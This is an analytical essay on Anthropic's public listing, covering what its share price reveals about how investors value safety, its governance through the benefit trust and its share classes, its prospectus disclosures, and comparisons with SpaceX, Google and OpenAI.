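Reports of Anthropic's total value differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, probably because some include shares that staff and others have a right to receive later. With those shares included, the company was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) put it at just over $1.3 trillion.

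### What the share price reveals about safety

If investors thought Anthropic's constraints made a disaster less likely, they might accept a lower return and pay more for its shares. In the simplest textbook formula, a company's value is

value = next year's cash flow / (r − g)

where r is the yearly return investors require and g is the rate at which they expect the cash flow to grow. Suppose a company will have $60 billion to pay out next year, r is 10% and g is 6%. It is worth $1.5 trillion. If its safeguards persuade investors to accept 9.9%, its value rises by about $38 billion. It rises by exactly the same amount if they expect growth of 6.1% instead, so nobody can tell from the price alone whether investors are paying for safety or growth.

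So far, share prices are little help in measuring how investors react to safety announcements. Anthropic's shares moved by more than 6% on at least four of the first six trading days after their debut. If a normal daily swing is about 10%, a researcher doing an event study would need a move of roughly 20%, or $300 billion in market value, before treating the reaction to one announcement as unusual. Longer trading records will make smaller effects easier to detect.

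Many other things could also have moved the price. Fiona Cincotta of the broker StoneX told Reuters that a slowdown in building data centres could limit Anthropic's growth, as Dina reported. Technology shares were falling generally, and a scandal at Nvidia had unsettled investors in AI. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) described the cause of the November 24 fall as "not immediately clear".

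The recovery is just as hard to interpret. AiSeek noted that it coincided with debate about proposals to slow some AI development. Investors might welcome a slowdown that also restricted Anthropic's rivals. But the shares rose 15.9% on November 30, and MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding Anthropic as of that day's close. Funds that copy MSCI's indexes had to buy the shares around then, whatever they thought of the company.

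Analysts have said little about safety when valuing the shares. Three brokers began coverage with positive views and price targets of up to $150. Will Hobbs, an investment manager who thought the price was too high, told Krudy he was worried about the size of the market and how well Anthropic could hold off competitors.

Before the filing, PitchBook scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 and said the score could fall to 5.5 or rise only to 8.5 once the details appeared. Its analysts wanted to know whether the founders would have special voting rights and whether the mission-related trust would keep its role. The score concerns who controls the company and doesn't measure the financial value of audits or safeguards.

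Control by insiders does not seem to deter investors. Jay Ritter, a finance professor quoted by Lichtenberg, found that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Special votes for founders may not have caused the better returns, because the most promising companies may be the ones that can insist on them.

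Index funds have an unusual reason to value constraints that protect the public, because they also own shares in the companies that an AI accident would harm. Suppose a fund owns 1% of every listed company. If a safeguard costs Anthropic $2 billion and saves other listed companies $5 billion, the fund gains $30 million. It would favour the safeguard, but investors who own only Anthropic would not. One analytics firm estimated that passive funds could buy up to 30% of the shares in Anthropic's offering, but these funds will have almost no say in how the company is run.

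### Who controls Anthropic

Directors of most American companies answer mainly to shareholders. Because Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, its directors must balance shareholders' interests with its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. They are not required to put the public purpose first. Courts will accept their decision if they were informed, had no personal stake in it, and a sensible person could approve it.

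Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty. Someone harmed by a cyberattack can seek damages under other laws but cannot sue the directors for striking the wrong balance. Before the listing, a lawsuit needed the backing of shareholders with 2% of the company, worth about $19 billion at May's valuation. For listed companies, Delaware requires 2% or $2 million of shares, whichever is less, so a modest investment fund can now sue. However, no court appears to have forced a benefit corporation to put its public purpose ahead of profit yet.

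The second part of the structure is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which owns a single Class T share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trust has five seats, and its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and choose their own successors. Lichtenberg named the four serving in October: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thought they looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

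The trust cannot order Anthropic to delay a model, but it can choose directors who might. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. The trust's board majority can also be fragile. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) counted seven board seats in early October, four of them for the trust to fill. One of those four was vacant, which left the board evenly split between the trust's directors and the others, and Amodei could break a tie.

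A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, including the election of directors the trust does not choose. Amodei owned about 2% of Anthropic before the listing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, so the founders could not have kept control with ordinary shares.

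Public investors own Class A shares and split the other 49.9% of the votes. Anthropic told them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". They gain influence in only two situations. If most of the founders cannot agree, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The founders also lose their share of the votes once the holding company has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days. Amazon, Google and other business partners mainly hold Class N shares, which generally have no votes.

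Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes on a few matters and no right to profits. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the trust's lawyers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explained that a supermajority of stockholders could act against the trustees' wishes, and that the required majority would grow over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had never shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The current voting arrangement partly answers this criticism, because outside investors now have too few votes to threaten the trust by themselves, but the founders and employees may be able to.

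### Who could drop a constraint, and who could keep one

If Anthropic's management delayed a model by 90 days and the shares fell by 20%, investors could sell, complain or sue, but they could not vote the directors out. The delay would probably stand as long as the founders and the trust's directors supported it. Investors' inability to remove the directors is Anthropic's strongest protection against pressure from the stock market.

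The same structure offers much less protection if management wants to drop a constraint. The trust could replace directors who allowed it, but the trustees would first have to find out, disagree and be willing to confront the founders. A shareholder could sue, but the directors would need only a reasonable defense, such as Kaplan's argument against stopping when competitors don't.

| | Power to make Anthropic drop a constraint | Power to make it keep one |
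|---|---|---|
| Founders | Strong, through management and their votes | Strong, if they agree |
| The trust | Indirect, by choosing directors | Indirect, by choosing directors |
| Public shareholders | Almost none while the founders agree | A lawsuit, with little chance of success |
| Employees | Some, by voting with the founders or threatening to leave | Some, mainly by threatening to leave |
| Amazon and Google | No ordinary votes, but influence as suppliers of computing power | The same |
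| Governments | Laws, orders and purchasing pressure | Laws such as the EU AI Act |

Most of the constraints that distinguish Anthropic from its rivals are still voluntary. The company can rewrite its safety policy, shorten its list of forbidden uses or stop limiting access to dangerous models, unless a law or contract prevents it. It could also give up its status as a benefit corporation. Since 2020 Delaware has let companies drop that status by an ordinary majority of votes, unless their charters are stricter. xAI began as a benefit corporation in Nevada and dropped the status in 2024, two years before SpaceX bought it.

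### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic told investors on the first page of its prospectus about the duty to balance their interests against others'. Inquisitr reported that Amodei, in the video shown to investors before the offering, spoke of managing the technology's risks carefully while running a viable business. An investor who later complained that Anthropic had given up profit for safety would find it hard to argue that the company had not disclosed the possibility.

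Anthropic also gave investors a reason to expect speed by saying that it needs to automate AI research to stay competitive. That need is consistent with its mission if a careful company can do more good by leading the field. But the directors could then justify almost any decision about pace, because they could argue either that a delay is responsible or that it would let less careful competitors get ahead.

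Chakravorti criticizes the warnings in the prospectus for serving investors rather than the public. They take up about 30% of the filing but cover harm to the public only where it might become a cost to Anthropic. He helped compile a register of 103 AI risks, which includes the harm to people wrongly accused by a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm. He wants Anthropic to publish a second document on the harm its products could do to everyone else. Delaware already requires benefit corporations to report periodically on how they have served the people they affect, but in his view Anthropic's disclosures describe its efforts rather than their results.

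The warnings also don't commit a company to preventing the harms they describe. Telling investors that its models might contribute to a catastrophe mainly protects the company, since investors who knew about a risk can hardly claim that the company hid it. Listing more risks in the prospectus extends that protection.

Specific facts are different because someone can later prove them false. Examples in the prospectus include the training delay and the share of revenue from customers who broke Anthropic's rules. The same facts would have been weaker evidence in an interview with Amodei, because investors could not have sued over them so easily. Legal liability for what a company discloses can therefore make the company easier to audit, even if its conduct doesn't change.

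Liability can also discourage candour. Chakravorti noted Anthropic's warning that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". A lawyer might reasonably advise the company to publish less about dangerous behaviour in its models, or to describe it more vaguely. Its reports would then be less informative overall, though more accurate on the points they cover.

### SpaceX, Google and OpenAI

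SpaceX shows that a developer without Anthropic's reputation for caution can raise just as much money. Its June listing raised $85.7 billion, according to Dina, and Tangermann put its valuation at $1.75 trillion. The $85.7 billion probably includes extra shares that SpaceX sold through its banks after the main offering, since reports still call Anthropic's $81 billion the record. SpaceX's shares also fell below their offer price, but only after about a month.

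The comparison is weak evidence of how investors price safety because SpaceX also launches rockets and sells satellite internet. xAI's $250 billion valuation in February was about a seventh of SpaceX's in June. If a scandal reduced xAI's value by 10%, SpaceX's would fall by only 1.4%, which is an ordinary day's movement for many shares. Investors who dislike xAI's approach to safety also cannot avoid owning part of xAI without giving up the rocket and satellite businesses.

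Google has the longest record as a listed developer. When it went public in 2004, its founders kept shares with ten votes each and told investors that they would not manage the company for quarterly targets. Its later caution with chatbots suggests that a listed company can hold back a product for years. Google changed course when ChatGPT threatened its business, and in February 2025 it dropped a public pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. Competition and politics explain the timing of both decisions better than the listing does.

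Founder control can also protect a company from investors who want more safety. In 2024 Alphabet's shareholders rejected a proposal that the company report on the risks of misinformation from generative AI. Because the founders hold extra votes, such proposals have little chance of passing without their support. At Anthropic, pension funds seeking more safety would face the same obstacle as hedge funds seeking faster returns.

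Anthropic's record around its listing is mixed. It dropped its unilateral promise to pause in February 2026, about three months before it filed confidentially for an offering. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that the company was worth only about $4 billion when it made that promise in 2023. By 2026 a pause would have put far more of investors' money at risk, so preparing for a listing may have contributed to the change. But competition gave Anthropic another reason to drop the promise, and it made its September commitment to outside evaluators as the offering approached. It has not been listed long enough to show any effect since.

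OpenAI's listing may provide better evidence. Stan reported that the company plans to go public in 2027, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said demand for AI shares far exceeds supply. OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, but a non-profit foundation controls it. Under an October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, its directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding on safety and security. A committee of the foundation can also stop a release.

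On paper, these terms are stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance, and government officials can enforce them, but they could still change. One critic of OpenAI's structure told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement if its structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation. Such a request would be unusually direct evidence of what investors think a constraint costs, because OpenAI would be asking to remove a specific safety obligation to sell its shares for more.
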